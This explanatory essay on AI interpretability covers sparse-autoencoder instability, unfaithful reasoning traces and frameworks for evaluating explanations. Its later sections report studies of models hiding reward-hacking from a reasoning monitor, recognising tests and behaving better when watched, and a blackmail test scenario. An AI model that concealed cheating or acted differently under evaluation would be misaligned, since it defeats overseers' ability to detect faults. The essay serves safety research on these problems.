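Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for finding features inside language models. An autoencoder learns a long list of features and approximates the model's internal activity at each moment as a sum of a few of them. Some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features this way and use the list to check that the model was safe, for example by confirming that it would never lie. That requires the list to depend on the model and not on chance.

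Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters. They paired each feature from one run with its best match in another and counted the pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. In Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, two runs of about 131,000 features each had only 30 per cent of them in common. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, two runs of about 33,000 features shared 42 per cent.

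The share of features found in only one run fell slowly as more runs were compared. Among nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of one run's features appeared in none of the other eight. Runs agreed less when their lists of features were longer, and more when they were trained for longer. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90 per cent of features recurred, but they used shorter lists and an older type of autoencoder that Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable.

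A feature that appears in only one run can still be easy to interpret. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when the feature would be active. The closest match in the other run was a feature for single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who had only the second run would have had no sign that the court feature was missing. Similarly, if a developer searched one run's features for one related to lying and found none, a run with a different random seed might still have produced one.

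Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful findings in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activity and predict the output. The unstable ones have little effect individually, and most respond to rare details of wording. Groups of unstable features also covered much the same space from run to run, even when the individual features differed, just as two surveyors can describe a field accurately with differently angled grids.

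Disagreement between runs doesn't prove that either is wrong, but it is a reason not to treat one run's list as the model's own vocabulary. Agreement doesn't prove faithfulness either, since an edge detector gives the same picture every time but reveals nothing about the model.

### Does a model's written reasoning match its computation?

A language model's reasoning trace, unlike an explanation written afterwards, can affect the answer because the model reads its earlier words as it produces the next ones. The trace may still leave out something that determined the answer. Researchers test for this by planting something that influences the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it, much as Adebayo and colleagues planted a hospital tag.

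In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern and instead contained plausible arguments for the wrong answer, so someone who read only the reasoning could not have spotted the cause.

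Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the same idea to newer models trained specifically to reason. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent, so a user who assumed the reasoning was complete would have been wrong in most of these cases.

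AI developers nevertheless use written reasoning to monitor their models, and it can be useful for this even when it is incomplete. Suppose a model mentions a forbidden shortcut in its reasoning a quarter of the times it takes it. A monitor that reads one such case will probably miss the shortcut, but over ten cases the chance of at least one mention is $1-0.75^{10}$, or about 94 per cent. This assumes that the omissions are independent. A model that always leaves out the same kind of influence could take the shortcut a thousand times without mentioning it, so a mention is much stronger evidence that the model took the shortcut than the lack of one is that it didn't.

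Using a model's written reasoning to train it can also make that reasoning less informative. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating on programming tasks, it learned to cheat without writing about it, so its reasoning looked better to the monitor.

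## What could be measured instead of trust?

People's trust in an explanation is a poor measure of its worth, since an explanation can look convincing even when the network it describes has learned nothing. Faithfulness is a better measure, but a faithful explanation may still not help the reader. Several research groups have therefore proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them.

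### Goals that nobody can state in full

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that some systems don't need to explain their decisions. Software that chooses advertisements doesn't need to because a bad choice does little harm. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system doesn't need to either, because engineers have studied and tested it so thoroughly that people trust it even though it isn't perfect.

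In their view, people need explanations when a problem is incomplete, meaning that nobody has managed to write down everything the model should do. This is different from uncertainty. Someone tracking a missile may not know exactly where it is, but she can put a number on her uncertainty and calculate with it. A bank that wants a fair lending model may be unable to list every kind of unfairness, so it has nothing to calculate. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five such situations:

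- Scientific understanding. Scientists want knowledge, but they have no complete statement of what would count as knowledge.
- Safety. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail.
- Ethics. A lender may protect the groups it has thought of and miss a bias it hasn't.
- Mismatched objectives. A clinical model might aim to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment.
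- Trade-offs. Privacy and accuracy may conflict, and people may have to settle the conflict case by case.

An explanation can help someone notice such gaps. Doshi-Velez and Kim list trust and reliability separately among the things an explanation can help people check, along with fairness, privacy and others. They point out that fairness and privacy researchers made rapid progress without interpretability once they had formal definitions. This fits Lipton's account of why people ask for explanations.

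### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that researchers relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it" to decide whether a model was interpretable. They propose three levels of evaluation instead.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with and without explanations |
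| Human-grounded | Usually laypeople | A simplified task | Online workers predict a model's output |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formal proxy | A program measures how few inputs a model uses |

Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence but cost the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim want them to include a demanding comparison with how much another person's explanation helps with the same task. A heat map might improve a radiologist's diagnoses but help less than a sentence from a colleague.

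Human-grounded tests are cheaper and suit more general questions, such as which explanations people can follow when they have little time. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or work out what change to the input would alter it. The experiments on New York flat prices were tests of this kind. Functionally grounded tests, such as remove and retrain, need no participants, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the kind of model or the proxy. Few researchers seem to have done those experiments, since papers on explanation rarely report any test on people.

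A good score at one level doesn't guarantee a good score at another. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest finding the connections between levels by filling in a large table that shows how well people do each real task (the rows) with each explanation method (the columns). Statistical analysis could then show which tasks have similar needs. A doctor at a bedside and a moderator reading a social media post both judge a single case quickly, so the same explanations might suit both. A biologist with days to study a dataset might need something else. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that the table would be very expensive to fill in. Twenty tasks and twenty methods would take 400 experiments, many of them with experts.

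Even with more money, researchers would struggle to carry out the proposal if people need explanations mainly where nobody can fully state the goal, because performance is hard to score in those cases. They can plant a known fault and test whether an explanation helps people find it, but then they have to assume that the result carries over to unknown faults.

### What could an explanation be worth?

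In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), Guo, Ustun and Hullman calculate how much an explanation could improve a decision before they test it on anyone. They define a decision task by four things:

- the actions a person can choose from
- the possible states of the world, of which one is true but unknown to her
- a score for each combination of action and state
- the probability of each state before she has any other information

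A signal is whatever information she has before choosing, such as a patient's record, a model's output or an explanation. The rational benchmark is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the signal relates to the state, and always picks the action with the best expected score:

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\mid v}\bigl[u(a,s)\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Here $v$ is the signal she sees, $a$ is an action, $s$ is the state and $u$ is the score. Nobody with the same signal can do better on average. Someone who ignores all signals can only choose the action that is best overall, which scores $R_\varnothing$. The value of a signal is $R_V-R_\varnothing$.

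In one example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. Performing the biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if she doesn't. Not performing it scores a fixed amount, here 0.5, either way. Missing the disease is still worse than finding it, because a biopsy would have scored half a point more.

Suppose patients fall into two equally large groups, and 70 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other have the disease, so 40 per cent are ill overall. A doctor who ignores the groups would score 0.4 by performing a biopsy on everyone and 0.5 by performing none, so her best score is 0.5. If she uses the groups, she performs biopsies only on the high-risk patients. She scores 0.7 on them and 0.5 on the others, for an average of 0.6. If the record contains nothing else useful, an explanation of it can raise her score by at most 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6.

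### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation has no value to an ideal decision-maker who already has the model's inputs and output. The explanation is calculated from them, so she could work it out herself, and reading it can't change her estimate of whether the patient is ill. If she has all the inputs, the model's output has no value to her either, because the model calculated it from them.

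Anyone who offers people explanations therefore assumes that they don't make ideal use of the information they have. This is a safe assumption, because no doctor can look at the pixels of a scan and calculate the exact probability of disease. An explanation may help her see what the scan implies. It may also help someone who has the probabilities right but chooses the wrong action.

The ideal decision-maker also knows how often the model is wrong and for whom, but a doctor with a new tool doesn't. Guo and colleagues use this kind of information to dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only when they let people verify an answer. Knowing the model's overall accuracy doesn't let the doctor verify its answer for a particular patient, but if the accuracy is low, she may decide to rely on what she can see for herself.

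The proof seems to fit a person judging a single case better than a developer judging a model. It assumes that the inputs and the output determine the explanation, which is true if everyone knows which model produced the output. A developer looking for a hidden fault doesn't know which model that is. Two models could give the same output for the same input while different internal features were active, so even an ideal reasoner could learn something new from an explanation of those features.

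### Three values for one explanation

Guo and colleagues distinguish three quantities. The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from the information in the inputs, $R_X-R_\varnothing$, which is 0.1 in the biopsy example. It doesn't depend on the explanation. If it is tiny, a researcher can stop there, because no explanation could improve the decision much.

The human-complementary value is the part of this potential that people aren't already achieving. The researcher records the decisions people make without explanations, calculates the best score an ideal decision-maker could get from those decisions alone, and subtracts that score from the benchmark. The behavioural value is the change in people's average score when they receive the explanation, and measuring it requires an experiment.

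Suppose the doctor partly recognises the high-risk group. Without explanations, she performs biopsies on 75 per cent of its members and on 25 per cent of the low-risk group. Within each group, her choices are unrelated to who is ill. The table compares three cases: she gets no explanation, an explanation that points out the high-risk group, or an explanation that only makes biopsies seem more advisable.

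| | Biopsies in high-risk group | Biopsies in low-risk group | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 75% | 25% | 0.525 |
| Explanation that points out the group | 90% | 10% | 0.570 |
| Explanation that favours biopsies for everyone | 95% | 45% | 0.505 |
| Ideal use of the groups | 100% | 0% | 0.600 |

An ideal decision-maker who saw only the doctor's choices could do no better than copy them, so the human-complementary value is 0.6 minus 0.525, or 0.075. The explanation that points out the group has a behavioural value of 0.045, which is 60 per cent of the possible improvement. The other explanation has a behavioural value of −0.02, although it led her to find more of the sick patients.

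The most useful part of the method is that it compares how much explanations helped with how much they could have helped. The meta-analyses found that explanations add about one extra right answer in 100, but that average doesn't show whether the explanations were bad or people had little left to gain.

A behavioural value can also exceed the theoretic value, which Guo and colleagues regard as a sign of a badly designed task. A doctor who biopsied everyone would score 0.4. If an explanation raised her score by 0.2, to 0.6, she could have gained half of that increase just by learning that most patients are healthy.

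### What the calculations found

Guo and colleagues applied the method to hospital records and chest X-rays, with the same payoffs as in the biopsy example. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly 25 per cent of the score without any information, so there was room for explanations to help. They calculated how much of this value each kind of explanation provided to someone who saw nothing else. Similar cases provided more than feature attributions from LIME or SHAP (another widely used method), but all provided much less than 0.12, so a doctor would still have to get most of the useful information from the X-ray.

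The percentage is less informative than the 0.12. In the invented biopsy example, adding one point to every score would not change anyone's decisions, and the gain from the groups would still be 0.1. But the baseline would rise from 0.5 to 1.5, so that gain would fall from 20 per cent of the baseline to about 7 per cent.

No doctors took part in the medical example. Guo and colleagues inferred what doctors would have decided by applying a set of rules to radiologists' written reports. They also put the human-complementary value at about 0.12, which would mean the inferred decisions achieved hardly any of the potential gain. This may be because the rules lost much of what the radiologists knew.

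Guo and colleagues re-analysed two earlier experiments with people. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, their answers captured only about a fifth of the available value. Heat maps made by LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (7 to 13), and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). Heat maps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7 (3 to 10).

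The last result shows that an explanation can have behavioural value without containing any information. Perhaps highlighting of any kind made people more willing to follow the model. A company that only wants better decisions might be satisfied with that, but better decisions would not be good evidence that its users understand the model.

In the other experiment, Bansal and colleagues' study of beer and book reviews, no type of explanation changed accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. Guo and colleagues calculate that nearly all the explanations could add little to what people could already do, and that a researcher could have known this beforehand. They recommend first observing a small group of people working without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what those people lack.

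Their last example is an audit of two language models trained on online comments, one with toxic comments included and one without. The auditor had to decide which kind of model had produced a set of internal features, and saw between one and five features from a sparse autoencoder. The theoretic value rose up to three features and then levelled off. The auditor's accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but rose by 2 percentage points with three and by 4 with five. Three features therefore contained most of the information, but the auditor used little of it.

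Guo and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3-14B, to simulate a human auditor, so its failure to use the features is weak evidence about what a trained developer would do. The gap still distinguishes a bad explanation from a good one that its reader can't use, and a developer might deal with the second problem through training.

### What has to be known first

To calculate these values, a researcher needs to know the true state, at least for a set of past cases. A hospital can get this from biopsy results, but a bank can't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the goal is to avoid every kind of unfairness, there isn't even a list of possible states. The method therefore works best on complete problems, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim think explanations matter most for incomplete ones. The audit avoids this problem only because Guo and colleagues made the two models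 themselves.

An explanation's value depends on the payoffs as well as the data. If leaving a patient alone scored 0.65 instead of 0.5, because biopsies were riskier, the groups would be worth 0.025 instead of 0.1. If it scored above 0.7, the groups would be worth nothing, because the best policy would be to perform no biopsies. Doctors who disagree about the risks, like those treating the baby who might have sepsis, could reasonably value the same explanation differently.

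When people disagree about the payoffs, Guo and colleagues propose repeating the calculation for every threshold at which a person would switch from one action to another, and reporting the worst result. This can be too pessimistic. In the biopsy example the worst result is zero, because at some thresholds the groups make no difference. The repeated calculation is more useful for comparing two explanations. If one has more value than the other at every threshold, it is more informative whatever the payoffs are.

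Images cause another problem because no two X-rays are identical, so an ideal decision-maker who learned from past cases could memorise the answer to each and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by sorting similar images into clusters and checking the result on new cases, so the benchmark depends partly on how they form the clusters. Doctors may also know things that the model doesn't, such as how ill a patient looks. Guo and colleagues therefore check whether people's decisions improve predictions made from the model's inputs. If the decisions do, they raise the benchmark to include them.

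### Judging research by the actions it enables

Much interpretability research involves no decision task. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a looser standard that doesn't require payoffs. They call research actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions toward some goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the insight.

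Orgad and colleagues assess such research on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action to take. A claim that findings "could inform safety research" scores low, and a fully detailed procedure scores high. Validation is how strong the evidence is that the action works. Early work on how language models store facts recommended no particular action, so it was low on both. Later researchers used it to develop methods for editing a single fact in a model without retraining it, which Orgad and colleagues rate high on both. They classify several proposals for verifying scientific models, meant to build trust in the models' predictions, as concrete but not yet validated.

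In one example from robotics, researchers estimated how much each training demonstration helped or harmed a robot's performance. They removed the harmful ones and matched or beat the best existing results with only 33 per cent of the original data. Other engineers can test this explanation by retraining the robot, without having to judge whether it is convincing.

Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to specify who would act on their findings. An AI developer might remove bad training data, a clinician might check whether the model's reasons make medical sense, and a user might decide to override an output. Auditors and policymakers need summaries of the whole system. A circuit that helps the developer could be useless to the clinician, so a single score for "interpretability" would hide the difference.

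It is hard to show that an action meets the definition, because someone might have taken it without the insight. An engineer, for example, might have found the same bad data by looking through it. The definition also allows almost any goal. A company that used persuasive explanations to make customers accept more of its model's outputs would be taking a concrete action and could validate it with sales figures. Orgad and colleagues say that actions should ideally lead to improvements such as better performance, safety or better-calibrated trust, but someone still has to decide whose improvement counts.

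### Comparing interpretability with simpler methods

Orgad and colleagues accuse the field of "grading on a curve", because researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another. If the goal is to change what a language model writes, for example, the obvious alternative to compare against is prompting the model.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 500 concepts, using two open language models from Google. For steering, a method had to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a method couldn't score well by making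 the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. For detection, a method had to recognise whether a concept was present in a text.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

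LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters. Difference in means subtracts the model's average internal activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. Wu and colleagues developed ReFT-r1 themselves, and it was the only method working on internal activity that steered the model nearly as well as prompting and fine-tuning. A program that only counted words detected concepts better (0.914) than the standard sparse autoencoder.

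Using labelled examples to choose the autoencoder's feature greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. A feature can therefore be good for detecting a concept without being good for steering. Researchers who had measured only detection might have drawn the wrong conclusion about steering.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders. Most of the rival methods learned from labeled examples of the concept, while an autoencoder learns its features from unlabeled data. Autoencoders are attractive because they might reveal a concept nobody thought of, which a test on known concepts can't measure. Wu and colleagues also concede that the automatically written descriptions of the features tend to be shallow, which partly explains the poor results.

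Better labels seem to help. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features with tags that people had given to online forum posts, such as "baseball". With these labels, sparse autoencoders steered nearly as well as the LoRA baseline, though still not as well as prompting. But they kept only the 50 best remaining matches between features and tags, so they showed that some features work well. A developer may need to control a concept that none of these features matches. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for research than for products.

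Steering at least has a goal outside interpretability. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods on how well they find mechanisms, which is a functionally grounded test. One of their tasks is to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They keep only a proposed circuit intact and replace the activity in the rest of the network with what it would have been for an altered sentence. Then they calculate the circuit's faithfulness:

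$$f=\frac{m(\mathcal C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures how much higher the network scores the correct answer than the answer that would be correct for the altered sentence. $\mathcal C$ is the circuit, $\mathcal N$ is the whole network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. If $m$ is 4 for the whole network, 0 with every component replaced and 3 for the circuit, $f$ is 0.75.

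Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used this number for two purposes. Suppose a circuit leaves out a component that works against the right answer, so that $m$ rises to 5 and $f$ to 1.25. This is a good result for a researcher looking for the parts that help the model succeed, but an error of 0.25 for one who wants to describe everything the model does. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two scores, each averaged over circuits of many sizes, so that researchers can't make a method score well just by choosing a convenient size.

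Mueller and colleagues also tested how well methods find where a network stores a particular quantity, such as whether there is a one to carry in a sum. A method that learned from examples of the quantity did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the network's ordinary neurons. Mueller and colleagues take the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress in the field, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which used the same benchmark, reports further improvements. For instance, researchers got better at finding circuits by combining several methods or by filtering out components whose effects were unstable. These improvements don't show that finding a circuit helps anyone make better decisions.

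### Does research have to be useful?

Some researchers think demanding useful results too early would be a mistake. In his talk *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), the computer scientist David Bau compared the state of mechanistic interpretability to a transformation in seventeenth-century Venetian glassmaking. According to Orgad and colleagues' summary, he argued that nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to useful actions, so researchers should be free to follow their curiosity.

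The history of fact editing supports him, since the work that inspired it would have scored low on both of Orgad and colleagues' dimensions. But people remember curiosity-driven projects that proved useful more easily than those that didn't. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work is necessary. They want the field as a whole to track what its findings make possible, without requiring every paper to have an application.

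*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Neel Nanda and colleagues, proposes a compromise in which researchers may choose a project out of curiosity but should then validate their findings on a proxy task, such as predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. A talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, argues for having an objective task because researchers easily fool themselves without one, and because even a true insight may turn out to be useless.

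*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older aim of understanding networks thoroughly. It recommends measuring progress by testing explanations ever more strictly, but acknowledges an incentive problem, since a researcher who applies a stricter test may end up with a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones. It proposes that the field give more credit for rigour. That would help with wrong explanations, but a developer choosing between two models would still need to know whether a correct explanation can help her choose.

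### Five tiers of evidence

In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) grade interpretation methods on five tiers, whose initials spell TRUST. Each tier requires stronger independent evidence than the one before.

| Tier | What a method needs |
|---|---|
| Task-aligned foundations | An accurate model, a faithful explanation and a relevant audience |
| Rigorous epistemic grounding | Review by independent experts, in a form they can check efficiently |
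| Unifying semantic understanding | Stable results that mean the same thing to everyone involved |
| Scope transferability | Success on dozens of datasets and tasks |
| Targeted prospective validation | New experiments or interventions that confirm what the method found |

The tiers include some sensible precautions. Sanchez and Yu want experts to review a mix of genuine and deliberately poor explanations without knowing which are which, because people easily find reasons to accept a plausible account. They also point out that "bias" means a systematic error to a statistician and may mean discrimination to a regulator, so two people can approve the same explanation while understanding it differently.

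Their main example is iterative random forests, a method for finding combinations of factors that interact. A random forest makes predictions by combining many decision trees. If two factors, such as two genes, often appear on the same path through a tree, they may interact. The method repeats the analysis on resampled data and keeps only the combinations that recur. Researchers have used it to study gene activity in fruit fly embryos, the way human cells edit RNA, and a disease that thickens the heart muscle. In the RNA study, it also raised the model's score on new data from 0.44 to 0.51 on a measure of precision and recall.

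In the heart study, biologists reviewed the method's findings blind, alongside random and middle-ranked combinations. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five suggested genes and interactions. In the fruit fly study, experiments supported 80 per cent of the top 20 pairs. Sanchez and Yu grade the method "robust" on three tiers and "partial" on expert review and transferability. None of the other three methods they grade does as well. One of them, which uses a language model to write stories that should activate a particular brain region, is also robust on the last tier, because researchers tested its predictions in a scanner. Researchers haven't addressed that tier for the other two.

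The case for random forests is weaker than the grades suggest. Sanchez and Yu say that the method's development inspired their framework, so it isn't surprising that the method does well. Yu also helped develop all four of the methods they grade. The last tier asks for new experiments, but the fruit fly experiments were already in the literature. Four successes out of five is encouraging, but with so few cases the true success rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent.

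The last tier also suits scientists better than developers. The laboratory experiments tested whether the method's findings were true of biology, which is what a biologist wants to know. Caruana's asthma rule correctly described what a model had learned, but it was valuable because it was false about real patients, and an experiment on them would have refuted it. Sanchez and Yu's tier could still cover this case if the intervention were to repair the model and measure whether patients did better, but a developer would have to choose that test over the more obvious one of testing the rule on patients.

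### Do these measures replace trust or specify it?

None of these proposals involves asking people how much they trust a model. Despite its name, Sanchez and Yu's framework grades evidence about methods, and none of its tiers measures attitudes. Orgad and colleagues mention better-calibrated trust only as one of several possible benefits.

When a person judges single outputs, Guo and colleagues' behavioural value could replace trust as the main measure of success. Unlike the two ratios for appropriate reliance, which count every error equally, it uses payoffs that can give more weight to a missed cancer than to an unnecessary biopsy. A hospital that knows explanations have improved its doctors' decisions has little reason to measure the doctors' trust in the model as well.

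Measuring doctors' trust could help researchers understand why explanations worked in an experiment but not on the wards. Participants in a study look at an explanation because the researcher puts it in front of them. A doctor who distrusts the software can switch it off, and then its explanations can't affect her decisions.

For a developer, the decision-theoretic approach makes trust more specific rather than replacing it. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote about trusting a model enough to act, but didn't say how much trust is enough. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model that has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault. Releasing a sound model scores 1, releasing a faulty one scores −20, and holding the model back scores 0. She should release it only if the chance of a fault is below 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent, so without more information she should hold it back.

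Now suppose an explanation method exposes 90 per cent of faulty models and wrongly raises an alarm about 10 per cent of sound ones. If it finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 1.2 per cent, and she can release the model. On average, using the method this way scores

$$0.9\times0.9\times1-0.1\times0.1\times20=0.61$$

compared with 0 for holding back every model. "Enough" trust now has a definition, and the explanation has a value that depends on how well it separates sound models from faulty ones.

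If a faulty model would do ten times as much harm to the public as to the company, someone deciding on the public's behalf would score its release at −200. They would release the model only if the chance of a fault were below 0.5 per cent. A clean result from the same method would no longer justify a release, so the method would be worth nothing to them, even though it is equally accurate.

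## Can interpretability show developers that an advanced model is trustworthy?

Before releasing a language model, a developer can run it on thousands of test cases. Even if it behaves well in all of them, she has to assume that it will behave the same way once people are using it. That assumption is safe for most products, which can't detect when they are being tested, but a language model may be able to do so and behave better in the test than in ordinary use.

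Interpretability matters most for faults that a model's behaviour might hide. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, worries that training could produce models that deceive people or seek power. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he writes that testing a model for deceit by talking to it is a bit like asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but nobody should rely on it. Interpretability researchers hope to look inside the model for the unintended aim.

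### Models that recognise tests

In 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector, a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested, while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent.

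The 0 per cent was clearly misleading, but 8 per cent isn't the rate in ordinary use either. The subtraction only partly removed the model's recognition of tests, so the true rate could be higher. It also altered the model, which may have caused some of the misbehaviour. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (2026) tests the technique on a model whose behaviour outside tests is known. The researchers trained it on documents describing a model that adds type hints (notes on the kind of data a program handles) to its Python code during tests but not in ordinary use. Steering made the model act during a test as if it were in ordinary use. This supports the technique, at least for a harmless habit that researchers had trained into the model.

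A model's written reasoning may not mention that it has recognised a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that the engineer who is going to replace it is having an affair, and the researchers see whether it blackmails him. In an example from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion. But when the researchers translated its internal activity into words, the translation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

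They made the translation with two further copies of the model. One copy, the verbaliser, takes the model's internal activity at a single token (a word or part of a word) and writes a short text about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activity. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers score as

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

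where $h$ is the original activity, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt version and $\bar h$ is the average activity. Always guessing the average would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. These pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The score rewards the verbaliser for writing text that the reconstructor can use, whether or not the text is true. False details are common. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can check such claims about the input, but they have no direct way to check claims about what the model was computing. They trust broad themes more than details, and they trust claims more when they recur at neighbouring tokens. The tone of the verbaliser's text is also partly an artefact of its early training, which used texts in which another Claude model had imagined what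 a model's thoughts would sound like (Dubach, 2026, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*).

To measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised tests, the researchers translated its activity at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as test-aware if any translation indicated a test. More than 5 per cent of responses were test-aware on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Dubach gives a rate of 26 per cent for SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, compared with under 1 per cent for real conversations on Anthropic's website.

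Counting a response as flagged if any one of its 50 translations is flagged makes the result very sensitive to grading mistakes. If the grading program wrongly flagged one translation in 1,000, it would flag about 5 per cent of responses in which nothing was amiss. The researchers chose their 5 per cent line after looking at 50 transcripts of Anthropic's staff using its coding tool. Two had been flagged, and both were conversations about designing tests. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so a result of 6 or 7 per cent means little, though one of 26 per cent is harder to dismiss.

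Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away. They also made the test questions more realistic, for instance by rewriting a chemistry exam question as a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness then fell or stayed the same on all 11 sets of tests. On the blackmail test, though, the measure showed less awareness than the model's written reasoning, because it samples only 50 tokens of a response thousands of tokens long. The researchers therefore use it to compare tests, not to estimate the share that the model recognises.

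A model can also recognise a test without acting differently. Opus 4.6 may write the same code for a SWE-bench problem whether or not it recognises the source. The Sonnet 4.5 result is more worrying than the 26 per cent figure because Sonnet 4.5's behaviour also changed.

### A brain scan for models

If developers can't rely on behaviour, Amodei wants them to be able to give each model a "brain scan" before release. The scan would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users get round the model's safeguards. Developers would use it as doctors use MRI, to find a problem and then, after treating it, to check whether the treatment worked.

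Amodei's argument depends on timing. He thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it unacceptable to deploy them without understanding how they work. Anthropic therefore set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei's own forecast was less optimistic. In April 2025, he said he would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. He acknowledged that although Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. In that case, the 30 million would be at most 3 per cent of them.

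Amodei didn't want governments to mandate scans yet, because it was unclear what such a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose how they test their models, including any use of interpretability. He also favored export controls on chips to gain time for interpretability research.

Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies mechanistic interpretability, which he once believed was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In May 2025, he explained in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* why he had changed his mind. He agrees that a deceptive model could say whatever its developers want to hear, and that faking its internal activity seems harder. But he thinks people who favour interpretability for this reason hold behavioural tests to a higher standard, even though interpretability has equally serious problems.

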